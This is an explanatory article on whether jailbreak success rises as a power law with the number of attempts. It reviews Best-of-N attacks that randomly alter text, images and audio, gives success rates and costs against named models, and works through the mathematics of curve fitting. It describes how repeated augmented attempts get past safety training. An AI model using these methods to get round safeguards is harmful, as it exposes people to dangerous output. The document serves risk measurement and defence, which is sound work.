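# Does jailbreak success follow a power law in the number of attempts? Evidence across text, images, audio and defences

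## Repeated attacks and what a power law says

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give a harmful answer despite its safety training. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or computer crime. This training works most of the time, but an attacker who can try again after a refusal succeeds more often than one who gets a single try.

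Researchers can measure how much more often attacks succeed when they are repeated. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) attacked models through text, images and audio, up to 10,000 times per request, and reported that success rises with the number of attempts along a power-law curve. If the curve holds widely, a developer could test a model with a few hundred attempts and estimate how often a far more persistent attacker would succeed. Later researchers have disputed the curve's shape, partly because they mean different things by "it holds".

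### Why a later attempt can succeed

*Jailbroken* (2023), an early account of the problem, identifies two gaps in safety training that attackers can exploit. The first is that safety training competes with other objectives, since developers also train models to follow instructions and penalise them for refusing harmless requests. The second is that a model learns to read many more kinds of input in general training than safety training covers, so it may understand an oddly presented request without recognising that it should refuse.

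Whether a given attempt lands in such a gap depends on chance. A language model produces its answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. A different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

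Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes the answer repeatable but in practice often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which engineers put one harmless question to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 named a birthplace one way and 8 another. The engineers traced the variation to rounding differences that depend on how many other users' requests the server is handling at that moment.

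An attacker can also vary the request between attempts. An augmentation is a random change to the form of a request that leaves its meaning recognisable, such as changing how text looks or how a recording sounds. A Best-of-N attack sends many randomly augmented versions of the same request until one succeeds or the attacker runs out of tries. It requires only the programming interface that companies sell to developers, and no knowledge of the model's inner workings.

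That interface also makes thousands of attempts realistic. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers can automate the process and run attempts in parallel, while most safety tests still allow one attempt or a handful. Cost doesn't rule out such attacks either. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of their text attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at about $14 for 100 attempts per request and $1,352 for 10,000, including the cost of grading the responses.

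### What the success rate counts

A *request* is one harmful task in a test set. An *attempt* is one attack input sent to the model, with one response judged, and the *budget*, N, is the number of attempts allowed per request. The *judge*, a model or a person, decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues had an AI model grade every response, and people then reviewed the ones it had flagged.

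Many of these studies take their requests from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, from cybercrime to misinformation, chosen because they break laws or widely held norms. Hughes and colleagues used 159 of them, all requests that come with no document or image.

Each request has a *per-attempt probability*, p, which is the chance that a single attempt on it succeeds. Researchers don't observe p directly, but record successes and failures and summarise them as the attack success rate at budget N, or *ASR@N*. This is the share of requests broken at least once within N attempts. The *failure rate* at N is 1 minus ASR@N. If an attack breaks 124 of 159 requests within 10,000 attempts per request, ASR@10,000 is 78% and the failure rate is 22%.

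Because ASR@N counts a request as broken if it yields a harmful answer at least once, a request that yields one harmful answer and 9,999 refusals counts the same as one that yields harmful answers half the time. ASR@N therefore measures what a persistent attacker can get out of a model, and it is a poor guide to how the model behaves on a typical attempt. Feng and colleagues point out that "ASR", with no number of attempts given, usually means ASR@1, but Mazeika and colleagues define it as the percentage of attack inputs that succeed. Two published figures labelled ASR can therefore both be correct and still measure different things.

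### The formula

The relation that Hughes and colleagues reported is

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. The left-hand side looks odd at first. It is a stand-in for failure: it is zero when the attack breaks every request, and it grows as the success rate falls. When success is near 100% it almost equals the failure rate. At an ASR of 95%, the failure rate is 0.05 and −log(ASR) is 0.051. At lower success rates the two drift apart, and at an ASR of 41% they are 0.59 and 0.89. So an exponent fitted to one of these quantities is not interchangeable with an exponent fitted to the other unless the attack is already succeeding nearly everywhere.

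A few months earlier, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had found in *Large Language Monkeys* that when models try coding and mathematics problems many times, the share solved at least once often follows the same kind of curve. One model solved 15.9% of a set of software tasks with one sample and 56% with 250.

A power law is easiest to recognise on logarithmic axes. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal additions: 100, 200, 300. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiplications: 100, 1,000, 10,000. Write y for −log(ASR@N) and take logarithms of both sides of the formula, and it becomes

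log y = log a − b log N

which is a straight line. Hughes and colleagues fitted their curves in this form, by ordinary linear regression, leaving out the first five data points.

The number a is the value of y at N = 1 and sets the line's height, so a model with a larger a is harder to break on the first attempt. The exponent b sets the steepness, or how quickly repeated attempts raise the success rate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, refitted the text results and got an a of 6.3 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These values correspond to first-attempt success rates of about 0.2% and 2.6%.

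An attack can have a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but improve faster with repeated attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a later OpenAI model. The attack that used random text augmentations did worse than the other at one attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A single-attempt test would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order for an attacker willing to make many attempts.

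### Power law against exponential

One would naturally expect repeated attempts to produce a much faster decline. Suppose each attempt at a single request has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that all N attempts fail is then 0.99^N, which is 37% after 100 attempts, 13% after 200, and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. This decline is exponential, meaning that every further 100 attempts reduce the remaining chance by the same proportion.

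A power law with an exponent of 0.28 can also stand at 37% after 100 attempts, but it then falls only to 30% after 200, 19% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. Removing a fixed proportion of the remainder requires multiplying the number of attempts. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 removes a little under half of the remainder, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 removes the same proportion again but takes ten times as many additional attempts.

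Each additional attempt therefore gains an attacker less, but this offers a defender limited reassurance because, under the formula, ASR@N still approaches 100% as N grows without limit. In the same data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the failure rate fell exponentially with repeated attempts at any single request but, for most models, followed a power law when averaged over all requests.

### A worked example

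Two measurements are enough to determine a and b. Hughes and colleagues' text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 41% of the requests at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000.

The natural logarithm of 0.41 is −0.89, and that of 0.78 is −0.25, so y falls from 0.89 to 0.25, a factor of about 3.6, as the budget grows a hundredfold. Since 100^b must equal 3.6, b is about 0.28. Multiplying 0.89 by the same 3.6 gives the value of y at N = 1, so a is about 3.2.

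With both numbers, we can use the formula to calculate the success rate for any other budget. We can check the results against figures Hughes and colleagues published for several budgets that we didn't use in the calculation.

| Budget (N) | ASR@N from the two-point curve | ASR@N measured |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 41% (used for the fit) | 41% |
| 250 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 | 57% | 57% |
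| 1,000 | 62% | 63% |
| 7,200 | 76% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 78% (used for the fit) | 78% |
| 100,000 | 88% | no measurement |

A curve with only two adjustable numbers closely matches the measured figures for this model over a more than hundredfold range of budgets. The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because the figures all come from one set of attempts rather than separate experiments. The researchers resampled those attempts in random order to average out luck. A power law fitted to the plain failure rate through the same two points does slightly worse, giving 64% at N = 1,000.

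The 88% in the last row is an extrapolation. Hughes and colleagues stopped at 10,000 attempts, and the figure assumes that the line stays straight up to 100,000. It also depends on how the line is fitted. Schaeffer and colleagues' fit for the same model, with an a of 3.4 and a b of 0.31, gives 91%, while the version based on the plain failure rate gives 87%. The attack would therefore still fail on 9% of requests under the first fit and 13% under the second, which is nearly half as many again.

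### Three things "general" can mean

Calling the power law general can mean that success rises with N in every setting, that the curve also has the same form, or that even the exponent is the same. Each claim is much stronger than the one before, and evidence for a weaker claim gives little support to a stronger one.

For a given attack and model, ASR@N can level off but cannot fall as N grows, because a request broken within 100 attempts is also broken within 1,000. On current evidence, the rise is often large enough to matter. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimates that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have 10 attempts. The models that Hughes and colleagues attacked are long out of date, but repeated attempts still help against newer ones. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material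 that an AI agent reads, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that allowing up to 64 attempts raised success from 2% to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and from under 1% to 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those attackers revised their approach in response to the agent, however, so the results cannot be used to judge whether success follows a power law.

The stronger claim, about the form of the relationship, is that plotting −log(ASR@N) against N on logarithmic axes gives a straight line for any type of input and any defence. Hughes and colleagues cautiously called the pattern "power-law-like" and reported it for many models across text, images and audio. Schaeffer and colleagues point out an exception in those data, where attack failures against Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, declined faster than any power law. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the line is never quite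 straight, because the exponent drifts as N grows. Such a gentle bend is hard to see when N varies by a factor of 100, but it could greatly affect a forecast well beyond the data.

A common exponent would be the most useful of the three, but it has the least support. If b were the same everywhere, one measurement with a small number of attempts would be enough to predict the whole curve. Hughes and colleagues described the exponent as consistent for many models. But the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues list for six models range from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini, and Feng and colleagues say that the exponent varies substantially with the attack, the model and the judge. If an attack succeeds on 41% of requests at N = 100, it would succeed on 76% at N = 10,000 with the lowest of those exponents and on 91% with the highest.

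## Experiments with text, images and audio

Almost all the evidence that one curve describes text, images and audio comes from a single set of experiments, which Hughes and colleagues released in December 2024 and published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. They ran Best-of-N attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests in all three formats, with up to 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and audio.

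The researchers attacked six commercial models through both text and images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google. They also attacked Llama 3 8B through text, along with two systems with extra defences. The audio experiments used the two Gemini models, the speech version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT's voice mode, and DiVA, an open research model built on Llama 3 8B. These models are long out of date, so only the shape of the curves might carry over to newer ones.

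For text, the researchers randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of the request. For images, they wrote the request into a picture and varied the lettering and background. For audio, people read the requests aloud and software altered features of the recordings such as speed and background noise.

A response counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if that information was incomplete, though Hughes and colleagues describe most successes as comprehensive. They switched off an optional safety filter in Google's interface, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. The Gemini results therefore reflect the model's own training without the added protection of that filter.

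### From one run to a smooth curve

Each request got one run, which ended at its first success. A request that broke on attempt 900 might have broken on attempt 50 with better luck, so Hughes and colleagues used bootstrapping, which creates many artificial runs by resampling a real one. They shuffled each request's record of failures and its one success 100 times, then plotted the average share of requests broken within N attempts.

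The shuffling affects the shape of the curve but not the success rate at the full budget. If a request broke on attempt 900, each artificial run is equally likely to break it on any attempt from 1 to 900, so it takes about 450 attempts on average. Fresh runs against the same request would typically take longer, so the early part of each curve is probably somewhat too high. A request that never broke fails in every artificial run, as though it were impossible to break.

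The error bars around the curves come from the same procedure. They include variation from the order of attempts but not from the choice of requests, which can matter more. With 159 requests, a success rate near 50% could easily have been 8 percentage points higher or lower on another set of the same size and kind.

### Success rates by model and input

The largest budget that all three types of input share is 7,200 attempts per request. At that budget Hughes and colleagues measured these success rates:

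| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 67% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% (speech version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 33% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 25% | 59% |
| DiVA | not tested | not tested | 87% |

Repeating and augmenting requests together greatly increased the success rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of text requests when each was sent once and unaltered, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. After 10,000 text attempts, the success rate was 94% against Llama 3 8B and 52% against a version with an added defence. In the conference version, Hughes and colleagues also report success against o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers.

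Image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on every model that accepted both. The gap in success rate was 31 percentage points for GPT-4o, but it ranged from 4 for Claude 3 Opus to 44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from the same developer. On both of Google's Gemini models, speech attacks had a success rate about 10 percentage points higher than text attacks.

The results in the table depend on the particular attacks as well as the type of input, so they don't show that images are the safest input. The image attack varied the picture's appearance, including its size, lettering and background, but not the words, and the researchers used a low-detail image setting for the OpenAI models. If a model can't read the picture, the attempt fails regardless of how well the developer trained it to refuse.

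In a further experiment, Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with a reusable opening passage optimised to weaken refusals across many requests. With a budget of 6,000 attempts, the combination raised the success rate with images from 45% to 100% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 32% to 70% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the combined attack succeeded less often with text, at 94%. Against GPT-4o with text, it needed 149 attempts to match the success rate that random changes alone had reached after 6,000. A curve measured with random changes alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a stronger attack would do.

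Models also differed in how early jailbreaks succeeded. For the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the text requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts did so within the first 100. For the two Gemini models, the share was only 22% to 30%, so a test that stopped at 100 attempts would have missed most of the requests that eventually succeeded.

### How straight the lines are

Hughes and colleagues fitted the power-law formula to each curve, using results up to 7,200 attempts. They chose values of N evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale so that the thousands of points at large N would not dominate the fit. They report that the formula fits well for many models and all three types of input, and that the exponent b is similar for many of the models while the height a varies widely.

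The published success rates for text can be used to check whether the slope stays constant. The last two columns of the table below give the slope implied by these rates between 100 and 1,000 attempts and between 1,000 and 10,000.

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Slope, 100 to 1,000 | Slope, 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
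| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 0.40 | 0.32 |

For the first four models, the slope barely changes over a hundredfold increase in attempts, which is good evidence for something close to a power law within this range. Three models have exponents between 0.24 and 0.29, while the three that were easiest to jailbreak have exponents mostly near 0.4 or above.

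Hughes and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's line curves slightly downwards, which means that success rose a little faster than the power law predicts. In the table, the slope changes from 0.38 to 0.39, a difference too small to matter much. GPT-4o mini's line seems to bend more, but its second slope depends heavily on a handful of requests. Only eight were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts, and the slope would have been 0.62 if six had remained, or 0.40 if ten had.

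By contrast, the attack success rate on Claude 3 Opus levels off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to grading. They stopped making attempts on a request as soon as the AI judge flagged an answer as harmful. If a person later rejected the flag, the request counted as unbroken even though the researchers had not made the remaining attempts. They give the same explanation for a plateau in the Llama 3 results. In their reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues found the opposite pattern for Llama 3 8B, a faster-than-power-law fall, so a power law fits the model poorly on either account.

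Even where the line is straight, a different formula may fit the data almost as well. Gemini 1.5 Flash has the straightest line in the table. Suppose its success rate instead rises by the same number of percentage points with every tenfold increase in attempts. Matched to the measured values at 100 and 10,000 attempts, this rule gives 41.0% at 1,000. The measured value is 41.6%, a difference of one request out of 159. The rule can't hold forever, since it passes 100% before a million attempts. But at 100,000 attempts it gives 86%, while the power law gives 79%, and the data can't show with much confidence which is closer to the truth.

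### Forecasts from 1,000 attempts

Hughes and colleagues tested whether the formula could predict results outside the fitted range, which is harder than fitting them afterwards. They fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts only, then extrapolated to the full budget, which was ten times as many attempts for text and about seven times as many for images and audio. The forecasts missed the final success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio.

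Forecasts were accurate for models with low final success rates, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and consistently too low for models with high ones. Text attacks on GPT-4o failed on 11% of requests after 10,000 attempts, but the forecast was about 16%, a 5-point error that overstated the share of safe requests by nearly half.

Part of the error comes from the bootstrapping. When a run ends at 1,000 attempts, every request still unbroken counts as unbreakable. This flattens the end of the curve, and a line fitted to a flattened curve underestimates later success. The full runs support this explanation. For each of the six models in the table above, a straight line through the full-run values at 100 and 1,000 attempts comes within 1.3 points of the measured value at 10,000. This suggests that the curve stays fairly straight and that much of the difficulty is in estimating it from a short run. It isn't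 a real forecast, though, because the full-run values at 1,000 use information from later attempts.

Hughes and colleagues tried to fix this by giving each request that had not been jailbroken a small, randomly chosen chance of success instead of zero. With text, this cut the forecast error from 5.0 points to 3.3 for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it made the image forecasts worse. They were too high by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose actual success rate was 33%, and by 26 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose actual rate was 25%.

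The researchers had tuned the assumed chance on a separate run against GPT-4o mini, one of the easiest models to break, and it was far too high for models that resisted well. How far the success rate will rise depends on how hard the unbroken requests are. After 1,000 failures on a request, one can conclude only that its per-attempt probability of success is probably below a few in a thousand, so it could be one in 2,000 or one in a million.

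### Random answers and altered inputs

Hughes and colleagues also ran controls to separate the effect of randomly sampling answers from the effect of randomly altering inputs in a Best-of-N attack.

They first removed the augmentations and sent each request 500 times unchanged, at temperature 1. Success still rose with the number of attempts, but much more slowly. On text, the attack succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests with augmentations as without, depending on the model. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it succeeded on 24% of requests with augmentations and roughly 7% without. On audio, augmentations made the success rate 3 times as high for GPT-4o and 4.75 times as high for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Unaugmented images never worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

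The lines for unchanged requests were also less steep, so the exponent depends on the attack as well as the model.

Resampling alone can still be effective. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, and an AI judge found at least one harmful response for half of the requests. A cruder judge that only looked for keywords counted the attack as successful for every request. Augmentation may matter less than Hughes and colleagues found when models have weaker safety training, because it has less room to raise the success rate.

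Hughes and colleagues then kept the augmentations but set the temperature to 0. The success rate of text attacks fell by between 0.7% (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Repeating a text request at temperature 0 without augmentations barely raised the success rate for any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Text attacks can therefore work through changes to the input alone. Temperature mattered more for audio, perhaps because audio models filter their input heavily and remove some of the variation that the augmentations add.

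#### Resending a successful input

Augmented inputs that had worked once usually failed when the researchers sent them again, 100 times each, at temperature 1. On average, text inputs produced another harmful answer about 30% of the time, images 25% and audio 15%. For text, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most inputs worked either nearly every time or hardly ever.

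Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack exploits randomness rather than finding reliable weaknesses. That seems right, but the inputs are not interchangeable. If only the luck of sampling mattered, resending a successful input would work no more often than sending a fresh random one. For a request that took 1,000 attempts to break, that would be around 0.1% of the time. The observed rates of 15% to 46% imply that some altered inputs are far more likely to work than the typical one, although even these usually fail.

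Success with audio is closer to pure luck. In a separate test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, audio inputs worked 15% of the time on average when resent, but the median was about 2%, so a few dependable inputs pulled up the average. Most inputs were also fragile. When the researchers reapplied the same alterations to the recordings, random differences in processing changed the files too slightly for a person to hear, yet the average success rate fell from about 15% to 10%. Making the speech 10% faster cut the average to roughly a tenth of its original level.

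Successful alterations also did not carry over from one request to another. None of 480 random combinations of audio changes worked on more than 4% of the requests on either Gemini model. The researchers found no link between the kind of alteration and the topic of the request. They also trained a statistical model to tell successful audio attempts from failed ones, using the alterations and the original recording. It scored at most 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker who learns this little from earlier attempts can do hardly better than drawing at random, so it is reasonable to treat the attempts on one request as independent draws.

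#### Some requests are harder than others

It is much easier to predict which requests will be hard to jailbreak than which alterations will succeed. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 requests by the number of attempts each one took, with the unbroken ones last, and compared the rankings of different models. For text, the rank correlations were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Two repeat runs against GPT-4o mini had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86 with the original run, so rankings from different models were almost as similar as rankings from repeat runs on the same model. The defended version of Llama 3 8B was an exception, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5.

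The ranking of requests by how many attempts they needed was more stable between runs than the number of attempts itself. The same request could take ten attempts in one run and thousands in another, and the numbers of attempts (on a logarithmic scale) generally correlated less strongly than the rankings did. Rankings also agreed moderately across text, images and audio.

Every model thus has a *hard tail* of requests whose per-attempt probability of success is close to zero, and these are largely the same requests for all models. This weakens the evidence that the power law is general. The curves for different models all come from the same 159 requests, in a broadly similar order of difficulty, so they are not separate confirmations. If the mix of easy and hard requests in that set happens to produce a straight line for one model, it will probably do so for the others. Another set of requests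 could give a different exponent or a visible bend.

### Later work on audio, images and video

Other researchers have since repeated attacks through audio, with far fewer attempts. They also found that success rises with the number of attempts, but they did not fit a curve to their results.

Of the audio experiments, *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allowed the most attempts per request. It played 600 random variations of each of 246 spoken requests to 12 models, including GPT-4o's audio version and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attack succeeded on 54.2% of requests on average, compared with 21.5% for a plain spoken version. Successful attacks took 57.7 attempts on average, so most of them came well before the limit. These averages combine very different models. Plain speech succeeded on 3% of requests for GPT-4o's audio version and 59% for LLaMA-Omni, an open model. The average number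 of attempts also doesn't show whether success on the remaining requests was still rising slowly or had stopped, so it can't distinguish a power law from a curve that levels off.

In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured success after different numbers of attempts, up to 20 per request. They tested ten open models on 100 requests and compared two ways of varying the audio. Altering the recording, as Hughes and colleagues had done, raised success from 7.1% for plain speech to 22.3% at 20 attempts. Altering how the speaker talks, such as the accent or emotion, raised it to 45.8%. Hughes and colleagues had found that changing the voice or accent alone added at most about 5 percentage points, but they had tried such changes one at a time.

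So the choice of what to vary made a twofold difference within 20 attempts. The two curves would need different values of a or b, or both, but 20 attempts are too few to tell which. Feng, Liang and colleagues may have stopped at 20 partly because of the time involved. Preparing and testing 20 versions with different speaking styles took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 3 seconds for one plain recording. They did not test closed commercial models.

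Reza, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak*, tested an attack that disguises a request and can spread it across text and images. They used it on 19 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are much newer than any in the original experiments. They report that it did substantially better than five existing attacks, but this comparison can't show how success grows with the number of attempts.

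*Beyond Text* (2025) compares models by type of attack for both images and audio, but does not measure how success changes with the number of attempts. It reports that Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more vulnerable than their predecessors. Newer models are therefore not always harder to break through images or sound, and their curves cannot safely be predicted from those of 2024.

Experiments with many attempts are rare even for text, where attempts are cheapest. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a follow-up to the original Best-of-N experiments, stopped at 100 attempts, when success rates were still rising. The researchers tried to extrapolate, but their curve did not fit the results they already had, so they drew no conclusion about what would happen with more attempts.

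The evidence for a power law in images and audio consists of six image curves and four audio curves, all from 2024. A search found no fitted curves for newer models and no comparable experiments on video.

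## Why an average over many requests can follow a power law

If each attempt at a request independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. But when Hughes and colleagues measured averages over 159 requests, the averages fell far more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues explained the difference mathematically by showing that the shape of the average depends on how p varies between requests, and above all on how many requests have a p close to zero.

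### Checking single requests

Schaeffer and colleagues first checked that individual tasks behave as the formula predicts. Their cleaner test used 128 problems from MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics word problems. Brown and colleagues had already generated 10,000 independent solutions to each problem using Pythia, a family of small open models. The version with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of the problems with one try and 57% with 10,000.

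Schaeffer and colleagues found that the failure rate on each individual problem fell exponentially, but the average over the 128 problems followed a power law. The exponent ranged from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest.

Their matching result for the HarmBench requests is much weaker evidence because each request's run ended at its first success. If a run ended on attempt n, reshuffling it gives N/n as the estimated chance of success within N attempts, which is a straight line whatever the true curve looks like.

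Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the attempts were not strictly independent, because of this stopping rule and because the attempts ran in batches of 60. They consider this a minor correction, and it doesn't affect their theorems. But the best reason to expect an exponential decline for each jailbreak request is that the attack draws its augmentations independently, rather than anything visible in the plots.

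### How exponentials add up to a power law

An example shows how the average can behave so differently from individual requests. Suppose half the requests in a large test set have a p of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on, with the share of requests halving for each tenfold drop in p.

After 100 attempts, almost every request in the 10% group has been broken, since each has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of remaining unbroken. In the 1% group, 37% are still unbroken, and the harder groups have barely changed. After 1,000 attempts, the same pattern has moved down one group. Almost all of the 1% group has been broken, and 37% of the 0.1% group, which has half as many requests, is still unbroken.

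The failure rate for the whole set is 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. It halves with every tenfold increase in the number of attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.30, because 10^0.30 is 2. Each request's own failure rate still falls exponentially. The average falls slowly because the requests that remain at each stage are harder to break than those that have already broken.

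The general argument replaces these groups with a continuous density f(p), which describes how common each value of p is among the requests. The average failure rate is

F(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

with the integral running from 0 to 1. When N is large, only requests with a p of roughly 1/N or less contribute much. A request with a p of 10/N, for instance, has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving N attempts. So we need to know f(p) only near zero, where (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−pN).

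Now suppose that near zero the density behaves like Cp^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. The failure rate is then approximately

F(N) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−pN) dp

where the upper limit can be infinity, since large values of p add almost nothing. To see how this depends on N, substitute u = pN. Then p = u/N and dp = du/N, and every factor of N comes out of the integral:

F(N) ≈ C N^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) N^(−b)

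The remaining integral is the gamma function, Γ(b), which depends on b but not on N. The failure rate is therefore a constant times N^(−b), which is a power law with exponent b.

When b is less than 1, the density Cp^(b−1) grows without limit as p approaches zero. The share of requests with p below a threshold t still shrinks to zero as t does, because it is proportional to t^b. With b at 0.30, dividing t by ten halves that share, as in the example with groups.

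### The theorem in both directions

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a tail is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. In the first theorem, the density must equal Cp^(b−1) near zero, apart from an error that shrinks faster than this term, but it can take any form elsewhere. Then −log(ASR@N) approaches CΓ(b)N^(−b) as N grows.

By the second theorem, if −log(ASR@N) approaches AN^(−b) for large N, the density of p must approach (A/Γ(b))p^(b−1) near zero, provided the density is well behaved there, without wild oscillations. Even without that condition, the share of requests with p below t must be proportional to t^b when t is small.

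The second theorem also assumes that no group of requests has a p of exactly zero. If 5% of requests could never succeed, the failure rate would level off at 5%, no matter how many attempts the attacker made. Something similar may happen in programming, where Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models solved none of the problems in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 tries each. That result can't distinguish a p of zero from a tiny one.

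A wide spread of difficulty isn't enough to produce a power law. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the failure rate is 1/(N + 1), a power law with an exponent close to 1 even after a modest number of attempts. If the hardest 1% of requests are removed, so that p is spread evenly between 1% and 100%, the failure rate is 0.99^N/(N + 1). By 1,000 attempts, the decline has become exponential and the failure rate is about 23,000 times smaller than with those requests included.

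If the exponents fitted to the jailbreak data, all below 0.5, reflect the tail of the distribution near p = 0, very hard requests must be much more common than in a set whose values of p are evenly spread. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated p for each request and found that a flexible family of distributions with power-law tails fitted the estimates well. However, a run of 10,000 attempts provides little information about values of p far below 1 in 10,000, which the theorem depends on. Later work disputes whether real tails keep this shape.

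#### The exception of Llama 3 8B

The theorem also explains why the failure rate for Llama 3 8B fell faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the attack broke this model on every request within the budget, so the data show no tail of requests with p near zero. Without such a tail, the hardest request eventually dominates the average, and the failure rate falls exponentially at that request's rate.

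This is compatible with Hughes and colleagues' 94% success rate if Schaeffer and colleagues counted the AI judge's flags before people reviewed them, though they don't say whether they did.

Breaking all 159 requests doesn't prove that the tail is absent, either. Suppose the true curve were a power law with an exponent of 1 and a failure rate of 10% after 100 attempts. The failure rate after 10,000 attempts would be 0.1%, which would leave an average of about 0.16 requests unbroken in a set of 159. The attack would usually break every request even though the tail existed. The explanation also isn't independent evidence for the theorem, because the estimates of p come from the same runs as the curve.

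### A worked example

The Beta distribution is a standard model for a quantity between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), where α and β are parameters. When p is near zero, (1 − p)^(β−1) is almost 1, so the density behaves like p^(α−1) and the exponent of the power law is α.

Feng and colleagues used a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4 to simulate a set of 159 requests. Its mean p is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. For any Beta distribution, they give an exact formula for the expected failure rate:

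F(N) = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

With these parameters, it approaches 1.69N^(−0.4) as N grows. The table compares the exact result with that for a test set in which every request has p = 9.1%.

| Budget (N) | ASR@N, Beta | Failure rate, Beta | Failure rate, every p = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 59.3% | 38.6% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 26.4% | 0.007% |
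| 1,000 | 89.4% | 10.6% | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 4.2% | practically zero |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish the two sets. After 100 attempts, about a quarter of the Beta set's requests are still unbroken, but almost none of the uniform set's are. With 159 identical requests, the chance that at least one survives 100 attempts is about 1%.

For a given mean p and more than one attempt, any variation in p between requests leaves more of them unbroken on average than if p were the same for all, because an attacker gains little from breaking the easy ones many times.

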